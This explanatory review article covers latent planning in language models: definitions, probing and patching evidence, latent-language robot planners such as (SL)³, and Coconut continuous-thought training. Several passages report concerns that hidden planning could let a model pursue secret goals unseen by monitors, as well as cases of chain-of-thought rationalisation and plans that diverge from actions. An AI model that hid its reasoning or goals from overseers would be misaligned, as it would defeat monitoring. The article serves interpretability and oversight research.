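# Latent planning in language models: how it is trained, detected and tested

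## What it means for a language model to plan without writing the plan down

Latent planning is planning that a language model does in its internal states without writing it in its output. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time, but it may select a later word, an answer or a course of action before writing any part of it. Some researchers train models to plan this way, and others look for such planning in models that nobody trained to do it. Both groups need to define what counts as planning, and existing definitions differ enough to change the results.

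### How a model produces text

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. The model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of them, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as a product with one factor per token:

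$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the text's $n$ tokens. Each factor concerns a single next token, given everything before it.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. Every layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from the current and earlier positions into the current one, giving some positions more weight than others. The second is a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. If $x_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

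$$x_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads of that layer add and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but lets all the layers exchange information. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

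This design could let a model store a plan. The residual stream at a position can hold more than the identity of the current token, and Elhage and colleagues believe that it often reserves part of its space for information about other tokens. Later positions can read this information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally restates the design, in which attention heads read the states at the current and all preceding positions, and the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions. Suppose a model produces a rhyme at position 17. It may have chosen the rhyme at position 10, in which case some hidden state between the two must hold that information until a later attention head reads it. It may instead work out the rhyme at position 17 from the text alone, and the finished line can look the same in both cases.

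### Written plans and hidden ones

Many models can also plan in writing, using a chain of thought to write out their reasoning before the answer. Those steps become part of the text, so they influence everything the model writes afterward, and anyone can read them. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as explicit if the planning representations are outputs of the model, and implicit if they are part of its hidden activations.

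A model can plan internally and also write a plan down, and the two plans need not match. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote a chain of thought that rationalised it. In those cases the answer seems to have shaped the written steps, though a reader would naturally assume the reverse.

Latent planning matters for safety because a person or program that checks a model by reading its output can catch a bad plan only if the plan is in the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, worry that a model with strong latent planning could work towards secret goals without alerting its monitors. They did not find this in the models they examined, which came from the open Qwen-3 family and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Those models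 showed little complex planning, though the ability grew with size. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also worry that if planning leaves no visible trace, tests of behaviour alone may systematically underestimate it.

The word "latent" has another use in this literature that is easy to confuse with the one above. In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that a researcher assumes lies behind the data but that the data do not record. For example, a researcher might have thousands of recordings of a robot doing household chores, of which only a handful have a caption such as "take the mug to the sink". The researcher can treat the missing captions as latent variables and train a model to infer them. A plan of this kind is called latent language, and because it is a sentence in ordinary English, anybody can read it once the model has generated it. A plan in a hidden state is a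 pattern in hundreds or thousands of numbers, which nobody can read until someone finds a way to decode it. This matters for oversight because latent language may make a system easier to inspect, provided that the system really acts on the sentences it generates, while planning in hidden vectors makes inspection harder.

### The accountant sentence

Hanna and Ameisen use the example of the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A natural ending is "an accountant". The article has to come first, but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word. The description alone doesn't determine the article, because "a bookkeeper" fits about as well. So a model that produces "an" and then "accountant" seems to have arrived at "accountant" before it produced "an".

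The output alone doesn't establish that the model chose "accountant" before it wrote "an". The model might have learned a crude association between financial vocabulary and the word "an". The correct probability of "an" is a sum over every continuation that starts with a vowel sound, and a network could in principle approximate that sum without singling out any one noun. A model can also avoid choosing a noun in advance by producing "a", which is much more common than "an", and then looking for a noun that fits. The smallest Qwen-3 models always predicted "a". To show that "accountant" came first, researchers have to find something inside the network that represents "accountant" and show that "an" depends on it, which is what Hanna and Ameisen set out to do.

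In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call the alternative to planning "improvisation". Their example is a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model that improvises writes the second line token by token and picks a rhyme, such as "rabbit" or "habit", only when it reaches the last word. If the model plans, it chooses "rabbit" before starting the line and then writes words that lead to it. Improvising can also produce a good rhyme. The small open model Gemma-2-2B finished the couplet with "a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had planned.

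### Reading and altering hidden states

Most evidence about latent planning in ordinary models comes from a few techniques, some of which only read hidden states while others change them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. The property might be a word's part of speech, or a word the model has not produced yet. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the hidden states contain information about the property in a form the probe can extract.

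In activation patching, researchers replace a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from a run on a different text, and observe how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which the patch changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". A clear change is good evidence that the state helps produce the output. It is harder to interpret a patch that has no effect, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for it.

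Steering means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state during generation to push the output in some direction. Maar and colleagues, for example, average the hidden states over many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token near the end of the first line.

A single number in a hidden state usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activations using a much larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called a sparse feature and, if the method works, responds to one concept, such as accountants. Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks with 163,840 features each, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly and the words they made more likely.

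### Why decoding a later word is not enough

An obvious test for planning is to train a probe on early hidden states and conclude that the model had planned a later word if the probe can predict it. Some work still reasons this way. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in future tokens hidden states could explain while two models generated random samples, and took a positive share as a sign of planning. As context built up, the share rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and approached 1.0 for a Qwen model.

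Hanna and Ameisen reject the test with the counterexample of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just produced 4, its hidden state has to contain enough information to produce 6, which might be no more than the current number and the rule "add two". A probe can use the same information to predict 8, 10 and 12, even though the model has not planned them. Similarly, if a model outputs the same token forever, its whole future is predictable although there is nothing to plan. The same doubt applies to the rising figures for the Llama and Qwen models. If the samples became more regular as the context grew, later tokens would have become easier to predict whether or not either model planned them.

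A hidden state can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that models encode linguistic properties even when the task does not require them. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the task did require the information. It trained a probe on the last layer, using only trials on which the model had given a wrong answer. In one setting the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance, which means the right answer was present in some form even though the model output a different one.

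Hanna and Ameisen also gave several models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They used a probe on the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. They then paired prompts that had led to different animals, and replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those of the other, at all layers at once. If those states had held the plan, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal did not change.

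This is strong evidence against a plan at that position, but somewhat weaker evidence against a plan anywhere, because the patch left the rest of the prompt intact and later positions could still draw on the original story. Hanna and Ameisen note that the intervention worked better on Llama-3 8B than on the other models, and that several representations might carry the plan together. But they also see a reason for doubt in how generic the sentences were. In one, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so nothing before "fox" pointed to that animal in particular.

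Ma and Rui use separate terms for information that is present in a model and information that the model uses. A position and layer hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the later rhyme word there substantially better than elsewhere. They are a "causally active planning site" only if a patch there, taken from a run with a different rhyme, redirects the output towards that rhyme. Probes at the line break did well on the largest models of three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information they found there.

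### Three definitions of planning

If decoding isn't enough, a definition of latent planning has to be causal. Hanna and Ameisen give the most demanding one. Under their definition, a model given an input of $n$ tokens engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$, so that $t$ is not just the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, as "an" licenses "accountant".

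The second condition rules out cases where a model only retrieves a fact early, as in their example "The capital of Texas is Austin". By the time a model has processed "Texas", it may already have a representation of Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later. This meets the first condition. But the word in between, "is", would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called. The model has not planned, by this definition, because it didn't choose "is" to lead to "Austin".

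Maar and colleagues use the same two terms for two stages of a process. In forward planning, the model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token, and in backward planning it uses those representations to generate the tokens before the goal. Their causal requirements are mainly in a separate definition, that of successful planning, which requires that the early representations causally influence the goal tokens and that the tokens in between make the goal more likely. Under these definitions a model can plan and fail, which Hanna and Ameisen's first condition rules out by requiring the planned word to appear. It is also easier to measure whether tokens make a goal more likely than whether they "license" it. Hanna and Ameisen concede that it is hard to quantify whether a context licenses one word in particular or would suit many.

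Nainani and colleagues define planning by the effect of suppressing a sparse feature. Roughly, a feature counts as planning if it points to a later token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes something in between, and removes the later token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the later token is due, they call it improvisation. They keep a "can't say" category for unclear cases, such as when suppression turns the output into nonsense, and they do not present their definitions as complete.

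This standard is stricter than the other two in that the very next token has to change, so a plan that first made a difference three words later would not count. It is looser in that the words in between only have to change, and nobody has to show that the original words helped bring about the planned one. Taken literally, the rule is hard to apply to the accountant sentence, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" to change. That is presumably an oversight in the wording, since Nainani and colleagues intend their criteria to apply at any distance.

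These researchers would label the Texas sentence differently. Hanna and Ameisen would call it forward planning without backward planning, and so not latent planning. Maar and colleagues would say that the first stage has taken place but not the second. Because suppressing "Austin" leaves "is" unchanged, Nainani and colleagues would probably have to classify the sentence as improvisation, even though the model had selected the answer well before it had to output it.

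Some of the disagreement in the published results comes from these choices. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested, from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen, who studied some of the same Qwen-3 models on the same kind of couplet, conclude that even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead. The two studies used different methods and different standards of evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, and counted it as evidence of successful backward planning if the remaining text still led to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a new rhyme and tested whether the resulting line suited that rhyme better than the original line did, and found that it mostly did not.

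## Learning skills and plans with unobserved text descriptions

Building a system that cannot act without a plan ensures that the plan comes before the behaviour. Household robots suit this approach because a task like heating an apple takes dozens of small movements but divides into a few steps that are easy to name. Few recorded demonstrations include descriptions of their steps, so Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, train a system to infer the missing descriptions. The system's plans are latent language in the sense explained above.

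### From a goal to sentences to actions

The system, which Sharma and colleagues call (SL)³, has two parts. A controller takes a goal stated in text and generates a sequence of text descriptions of subtasks. An executor takes one description, together with images from the robot's camera, and generates low-level actions until it outputs a STOP signal. The controller then generates the next description. Both parts are transformers initialized from T5-small, a small pretrained language model.

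Take the goal "slice a heated apple". The trained controller generated eight descriptions for it, here slightly shortened:

1. Find the apple.
2. Pick up the apple on the counter.
3. Go to the microwave.
4. Put the apple in the microwave, close the door and turn it on for five seconds.
5. Find the knife.
6. Pick up the yellow knife on the counter.
7. Find the apple.
8. Slice the apple in the microwave.

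The executor receives these one at a time. For the first, it has to produce a series of forward steps and turns. For the fourth, it should open the microwave, put the apple in, close the door, switch the microwave on and stop. (Sharma and colleagues print only the plan for this goal, so the actions here are an illustration.) Seven of the 12 possible actions involve handling objects, and for those the system also has to pick out the right object in the image. In the training demonstrations, food is heated only after slicing, so the controller had put familiar steps into a new order.

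The probability model follows the same structure. Let $d$ be a demonstration, made up of actions $a$ and images $o$, and let $g$ be its goal. Let $\tau$ be the descriptions, and let $\alpha$ be the alignment, which assigns every action to one description and so cuts the demonstration into segments $s$. Then

$$p(d,g,\tau,\alpha)\;\propto\;\prod_{s}\Big[\pi^{C}(\tau_s\mid\tau_{<s},g)\;\Big(\prod_{i}\pi^{E}(a_{s,i}\mid a_{s,<i},\,o_{s,\le i},\,\tau_s)\Big)\;\pi^{E}(\text{STOP}\mid a_s,o_s)\Big]$$

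The first factor is the controller's probability of the next description, given the goal and the descriptions so far. The second is the executor's probability of each action in the segment. The third is the executor's probability of stopping where the segment ends. The formula leaves out how the simulator responds to actions and how common each goal is, because neither depends on the system.

The goal $g$ appears only in the controller's factor, so it can affect the robot's behaviour only through the description. Activation patching is not needed to establish that the description affects the actions.

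### Training with most of the descriptions missing

There are two sets of training data. In the small set $D^{ann}$, every demonstration has a list of descriptions, though nothing marks where one step ends and the next begins. The demonstrations in the large set $D$ have only a goal. Training looks for the missing descriptions $\hat\tau$, the alignments $\hat\alpha$ and the network parameters $\theta$ that together make all the data as probable as possible:

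$$\max_{\hat\tau,\,\hat\alpha,\,\theta}\;\sum_{(d,g)\in D}\log p(d,g,\hat\tau,\hat\alpha)\;+\sum_{(d,g,\tau)\in D^{ann}}\log p(d,g,\tau,\hat\alpha)$$

Sharma and colleagues improve one of the three unknowns at a time, holding the other two fixed, and then repeat the cycle. They cannot solve for all three at once because there are infinitely many possible sentences.

The first step is to find the segment boundaries. The executor can't do this at first because it has had no STOP signal to learn from. For the first round, they instead fit a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model which assumes that the actions come from a few recurring modes. They use three modes and place a boundary wherever the mode changes. This crude method assigned 87.9% of actions correctly when checked against ALFRED's true boundaries.

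From the second round on, the executor itself scores the boundaries. A good boundary is one that makes the actions on each side probable given their descriptions. There are about two billion ways to cut 50 actions into 10 segments, but the best one can be built up from shorter pieces. If $S(i,j)$ is the best score for dividing the first $i$ actions among the first $j$ descriptions, then

$$S(i,j)=\max_{k<i}\Big[S(k,j-1)+\log\pi^{E}(a_{k+1:i}\mid o_{k+1:i},\tau_j)\Big]$$

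The algorithm tries every possible start $k$ for the last segment and reuses the best score for everything before it. For 50 actions and 10 descriptions, this takes roughly 12,000 comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues next infer the missing descriptions. They use the annotated set to train a separate inference network to describe a segment, given the goal, the segment's actions and the following segment's actions. They then run this network on the unannotated demonstrations and keep its highest-scoring sentence for each segment. The human annotations stay fixed throughout.

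The last step in the cycle is ordinary supervised training. The controller learns to generate the current descriptions from the goals, and the executor learns to generate each segment's actions from its description. The inference network is also retrained on the current labels, many of which are its own earlier output. If it mislabels a type of step early on, the mistake can feed back into later rounds. The roughly 2,000 human-labelled examples are the main protection against this.

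### Results in simulated homes

Sharma and colleagues tested (SL)³ in ALFRED, a simulator with 120 household rooms, 8,055 expert demonstrations and 25,743 human-written English instructions for those demonstrations. Systems in ALFRED usually get step-by-step instructions, but here they got only the goal at test time. In the 10% condition, (SL)³ trained on 2,000 annotated and 19,000 unannotated examples. Another version trained on 21,000 annotated examples.

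Besides text that people had written, the training labels contained a small amount of ground-truth plan information. ALFRED's navigation instructions describe routes, which no controller could generate for a room it knows nothing about. Sharma and colleagues therefore replaced these instructions with short templates such as "Find the knife", and took the object's name from the formal plan that ALFRED stores with each demonstration.

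On single subtasks, (SL)³ succeeded 50% of the time with 10% of the annotations and 53% with all of them. A flat network that maps goals directly to actions succeeded 25% of the time. A two-level system that had the same architecture as (SL)³ and all the annotations, but never divided demonstrations into segments, reached 39%. Matching each sentence to its own stretch of actions apparently helped more than having ten times as many sentences.

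These averages weight eight types of subtask equally, although one of them, navigation, takes up about 80% of the actions. The fully annotated (SL)³ completed 82% of cooling subtasks but only 15% of navigation subtasks, about the same as the flat network's 14%. The apple plan above has four navigation steps. If each succeeds independently 15% of the time, all four would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. Consistent with this estimate, (SL)³ on its own completed 0.0% of whole tasks.

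Sharma and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, this time counting a subtask as correct only if the predicted actions matched the expert's exactly, ignoring the choice of object in the image. The 10% version scored 56%. It scored 52% when trained only on the annotated demonstrations, with no inferred descriptions, and 49% when it started from random weights instead of a pretrained language model. Using the true segment boundaries raised the score to 65%. Inferring the missing plans, the method's main idea, therefore added four points, compared with seven from pretraining and nine from true boundaries.

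Another test casts some doubt on how much the hierarchy helps. Replacing each navigation subtask with a single teleport action shortened the average demonstration from 50 actions to 9 and nearly eliminated the differences between systems. (SL)³ scored 55.6%, the two-level system without segments 56.7% and the flat network 53.6%. Much of the benefit of text plans in the main experiment seems to have come from separating navigation from other subtasks, and text plans made little difference for short tasks.

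### Does it rival systems that had the true plans?

In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues claim that (SL)³ performs comparably to the state of the art and better than several methods with access to ground-truth plans during training and evaluation. The claim refers to variants of (SL)³ that had outside help with navigation. One variant passed every description starting with "Find" to the navigation module of HLSM, an earlier ALFRED system by Blukis and colleagues. Another passed these descriptions to a planner that had true information about the rooms.

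| System | Information beyond the goal | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| (SL)³ alone | 10% of the training descriptions | 0.0% |
| (SL)³ with HLSM's navigation | the same, plus a trained navigation module | 16.1% |
| HLSM, as Sharma and colleagues reran it | plans derived by hand-written rules in training | 17.2% |
| HiTUT | formal plans and alignments in training | 11.1% |
| FILM | formal plans and alignments in training | 20.1% |
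| ABP | human instructions in training and at test time | 12.6% |
| (SL)³ with a planner | true information about the rooms at test time | 40.4% |

The claim is accurate. With borrowed navigation, (SL)³ comes close to HLSM and beats ABP and four weaker systems, all of which had written instructions at test time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plans, because ABP and (SL)³ also navigate by different methods. The 40.4% figure can't be fairly compared with the other systems' results, since none of them had true information about the rooms. I would read it as a rough upper estimate of what the rest of (SL)³ could do if navigation were solved.

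Scores also depend on whether the test rooms appear in the training data. *RePlan-Bot* (2026) lists official ALFRED scores for both cases. ABP completed 44.6% of tasks in familiar rooms and 15.4% in new ones, while HLSM completed 25.1% and 16.3%. The 12.6% that Sharma and colleagues give for ABP looks like a new-room figure. In familiar rooms, a system at HLSM's level would have scored far below ABP.

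Access to the true steps may be only a small advantage. RePlan-Bot, a modular system in which a language model checks and repairs the list of subgoals, improved by only 2.8 points in either kind of room when it also received step-by-step instructions, and FILM improved by about 3. Beating a system that had the instructions is therefore weaker evidence of good inferred plans than it might seem.

### The parent idea

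The approach comes from Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, who used sentences in place of the numerical parameters that a model would normally learn for each new task. In one experiment the model has four images that share some property, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and has to decide whether a fifth image has it too. A network $f$ first learns from other properties, with descriptions, to judge whether an image fits a description. For a new property nobody supplies a description, and the system searches for the sentence $w$ that makes $f$ fit the examples best:

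$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_j L\big(f(x_j;\eta,w),\,y_j\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is an example, $y_j$ its correct answer, $L$ the size of the error and $\eta$ the fixed weights of $f$. Given the examples, a second network generates candidate sentences, and the system keeps the one with the smallest error.

This method reached 70% accuracy on the images, against 64% for the best method without such a search and 78% when the system received the true description. On a task of inferring a text-editing rule from five examples, it reached 76% against 62%. Most of that gain came from the search. On the validation set, using a single proposed sentence gave 66%, no better than the method without sentences, while choosing among 100 gave 80%. Human-written descriptions gave only 75%, partly because some annotators had written uninformative ones such as "I have no idea".

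(SL)³ accepts the sentence its inference network scores highest without checking whether the executor, given that sentence, would reproduce the actions. This may partly explain why the inferred descriptions added only four points, although Sharma and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Andreas and colleagues also found that the sentences their system chose for images rarely matched the true descriptions, even when its answers were right. An incorrect description can still improve predictions. For example, if the rule involved a circle, a description that got only the circle right was sometimes enough to reject the fifth image.

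### Text plans in 2025 and 2026

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies the statistical treatment, previously used for robots, to ordinary text. It treats a passage as the result of thoughts that its writer left out. In each round, the current model proposes several candidate thoughts for a passage. The method weights the candidates and draws one in proportion to its weight, and the next model trains on the result. The method includes this selection step, which (SL)³ lacks, because a model may learn nothing from thoughts it has simply made up.

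Most recent work in robotics keeps the two levels but changes where the descriptions come from. Sharma and colleagues had to train an inference network on 2,000 examples, whereas researchers can now use a large general model. *PDRVLA* (2026) reuses existing step labels where it can and uses the open model Qwen3.8-27B to predict boundaries and descriptions for the rest, which gives labels for about 1.88 million episodes, or 20,101 hours. *I See What You Want* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to propose an ordered list of actions from the instruction and the first frames alone, then looks for the matching moments in the video. Because the list describes what should happen, a demonstration that took an unusual route could get the wrong labels.

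*Cortex* (2026) labels more than 4,000 hours of recordings and, for its real-world demonstrations, finds the boundaries with dynamic programming, much as (SL)³ did. It also limits descriptions to 32 templates, such as "[Unscrew] [object]". The paper tests several text planners with the same low-level model, π0.5, on LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks. Without a planner, π0.5 completed 92.4% of the tasks. It completed 72.0% with GPT-5.4 writing the subtasks, 91.0% with Gemini-3.1-Pro and 95.5% with Cortex's own planner. OpenVLA-OFT, a different system without a text planner, reached 94.5%. GPT-5.4 is presumably far more capable in general than Cortex's planner, so a good plan in English isn't enough. The low-level model also has to have learned which movements the planner's sentences refer to.

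More detailed language seems to help in training. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) relabels each segment of existing demonstrations from four angles and then selects the best kind of description for each task. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) compares levels of detail. In one of its two settings, robots given ideal instructions at test time succeeded about 41% of the time after training on the current subtask alone, and about 52% after training on the goal plus varied instructions at several levels. With instructions from Claude Fable 5, the success rates were about 38% and 49%. Each condition had two training runs, whose results agreed closely.

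Software agents can also benefit from demonstrations without any training. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) gave agents 43 tasks and found that they passed 76.7% with no demonstration, 86.0% with a plain log of actions and 90.7% with the same log grouped under named subgoals. The difference between no demonstration and the grouped log is statistically significant. The two kinds of log differ by only two tasks, which is too few to conclude that grouping helps. Demonstrations made no difference when the task description was already precise.

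*Hindsight Planner* (2024) shows how much the lower level can matter on ALFRED. It plans with a prompted language model and reuses HLSM's navigation, perception and control. It completed 25.5% of tasks in familiar rooms and 18.8% in new ones, close to HLSM's scores, though it needed only a few labelled examples for planning.

Later systems do much better. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) prompts DeepSeek-V3 to break a goal into smaller ones during the task, without training on any ALFRED demonstrations, and reaches 39.9% and 41.2%. RePlan-Bot, from the goal alone, reaches 49.2% and 44.8%. Zhai and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their system on validation tasks in new rooms. Prompting for one action at a time completed 14.0% of the tasks. Breaking the goal into a tree of subgoals raised this to 24.7%, and adding a short written record of objects seen and actions tried raised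 it to 40.2%. The (SL)³ controller from 2021 may have done worse partly because it has no record of what happened when the robot tried to carry out its sentences. It works only from the goal and the sentences it has already written.

### What a readable plan leaves out

Sharma and colleagues built (SL)³ so that the description helps cause the actions. Its success therefore shows that English sentences are a useful intermediate step between goals and movements. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model, which has no such step, forms plans in its hidden states. The controller is itself a small language model that generates one token at a time, but the experiments didn't examine its internal states, so they don't show that it forms such plans either. When it outputs "Find the apple", it may already represent slicing, or it may select slicing only seven sentences later.

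The executor's actions depend on its camera images, its own earlier actions in the segment and habits learned in training, as well as on the description. The apple plan mentions a yellow knife on the counter, but the controller receives no images that could show whether one is there. It presumably generated the phrase because annotators often wrote such things. If the only knife is black and lies on a table, the executor has to ignore the stated colour and location, and someone reading the plan can't tell which details it ignores. The plan also closes the microwave and never mentions opening it again before slicing the apple inside. In another published plan, for cleaning and cooling a carrot, the first step is to find the lettuce.

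Training can also change what the words mean to the system. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) studied a strategy game in which one model sends a message such as "build unit X" and a second model acts on it. When the two learned together by reinforcement, which rewarded winning but not using words correctly, the second model sometimes built a different unit from the one in the message. Training on several tasks at once reduced this mismatch, measured as the probability of a wrong unit summed over all messages, from 2.98 to 1.98. (SL)³ learns by imitation with some fixed human labels, so it has more protection against this drift.

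Newer robot models often generate the written plan and the movements within one network, which makes the link between them weaker than in (SL)³. *Do What You Say* (2025) reports that these models' written plans are often correct and that most failures happen because the actions don't follow them. Someone monitoring the robot may therefore read a correct plan while the robot does something else. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement between plan and action is necessary but not sufficient, and checks every stage from the description of the scene to the final movement. This seems right, because if one hidden computation produces both the plan and the action, they will agree even though the plan had no effect on the action.

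*τ₀-VLA* (2026) keeps the stricter design, in which a high-level model generates the subtask and a low-level model receives it as its command. This lets a researcher replace "pick up the knife" with "pick up the spoon", keep everything else fixed and see whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly. The test covers only the behaviour that the subtask text controls. The low-level model determines the rest, such as how the robot approaches the spoon and whether it hits other objects on the way.

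Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* that describing skills in words is restrictive when the best set of skills is hard to specify that way. They still use a language model to cut demonstrations into pieces of up to five actions and describe each one. A second stage then merges the pieces into longer skills and represents each skill by a learned code. The descriptions guide this stage but are absent when the agent faces a new task, so there is no text description of its skills to read while it acts.

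## Training models to reason in hidden vectors instead of words

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a method for training a language model to work through a problem in vectors that it never converts into words. Unlike the household robot's controller, which had to state each step in English, a Coconut model writes no text between the question and the answer. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* because they considered words inefficient for reasoning. Most tokens in a written chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on each.

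### Feeding a hidden state back in

A model that reasons in writing has to squeeze every step through single tokens. After each one, the next input is the embedding $e(x_{t+1})$ of the chosen token $x_{t+1}$, a fixed vector that stands for it. Coconut instead uses the hidden state $h_t$ from the last layer as the next input. If $z_{t+1}$ is the input vector at position $t+1$, then

$$z_{t+1}=\begin{cases}e(x_{t+1}) & \text{when the model is writing}\\ h_t & \text{when it is reasoning in vectors}\end{cases}$$

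Hao and colleagues call each hidden state fed back this way a continuous thought. Special tokens mark the start and end of the continuous thoughts, after which the model writes normally. The researchers fixed the number of thoughts in advance because training a classifier to decide when to stop worked no better.

The loop lets the model compute for longer before it answers. Each continuous thought has been through every layer when it returns to the bottom one, so six thoughts allow a chain of computation seven passes long before the first word of the answer. Written reasoning also allows longer computation, but it returns only the chosen token to the bottom layer. Training can also trace an error in the answer back through the vectors, which it can't do through a discrete choice of token. The loop is slow because $n$ thoughts require $n+1$ passes that have to run one after another.

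### Replacing the written steps in stages

Training starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems with written solutions. In the initial stage the model learns to write out each solution in full. At stage $k$, Hao and colleagues delete the first $k$ written steps and put $k\times c$ continuous thoughts in their place, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. The loss counts only the text that is left:

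$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\sum_{j}\log p\big(y_j\mid \text{question},\,h^{(1)},\dots,h^{(kc)},\,y_{<j}\big)$$

Here $h^{(1)},\dots,h^{(kc)}$ are the continuous thoughts and $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the remaining steps and answer.

One training problem lists about two dozen facts about invented categories and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The written solution has three sentences: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. At stage 1, a single vector replaces the first sentence, and the model still has to write the other two and the answer. By stage 3, vectors have replaced all three sentences, and the model writes only the answer.

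The loss rewards the vector only for helping to predict what comes next, not for encoding the missing sentence. Hao and colleagues think this could let the model find a better representation than the sentence. But if the model can predict the rest from the question alone, the vector may contribute nothing.

### Scores against written reasoning

Hao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They used GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, the existing ProntoQA and their own ProsQA. They built ProsQA to require more search. Its average puzzle has 23 nodes (people and categories), 36 links between them, and a shortest solution of 3.8 steps. By the end of training, each Coconut model used six continuous thoughts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

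| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Direct answer, no written steps in training | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

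On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning and generated 14 tokens per problem instead of 49. The model that reasoned in writing often stated links that the puzzle didn't contain, or followed real links to the wrong category. On GSM8k, Coconut scored almost 9 points lower than written reasoning.

The lower half of the table matters more for latent planning. A pause token is a learned token that is the same every time, so it doesn't carry the previous step's result back to the bottom layer. With the same training stages, GPT-2 scored 96.6% on ProsQA when pause tokens replaced the deleted steps and 95.5% when nothing did, so almost all of the gain came from the training schedule. Continuous thoughts added much only on GSM8k, where they scored about 10 points higher than pause tokens. Hao and colleagues acknowledged that computing capacity may not be what limits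 a model on the logic puzzles, yet they took their main evidence for search from ProsQA.

### Can one vector hold several branches?

Hao and colleagues examined what a continuous thought contained by making the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts and recording the probability of each category name. In their worked example, a person named Alex belongs directly to four categories. After one thought, the most likely category was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which is reached through "grimpus" rather than "lempus". A model that kept only the most likely category at the first step would have continued from "lempus". Hao and colleagues concluded that the model performs something like breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one depth before going deeper. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought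 than after the second.

This is weak evidence for parallel search, because every language model spreads probability over several next words when it is uncertain. The search account is right only if the vector represents the separate branches and later computation uses them.

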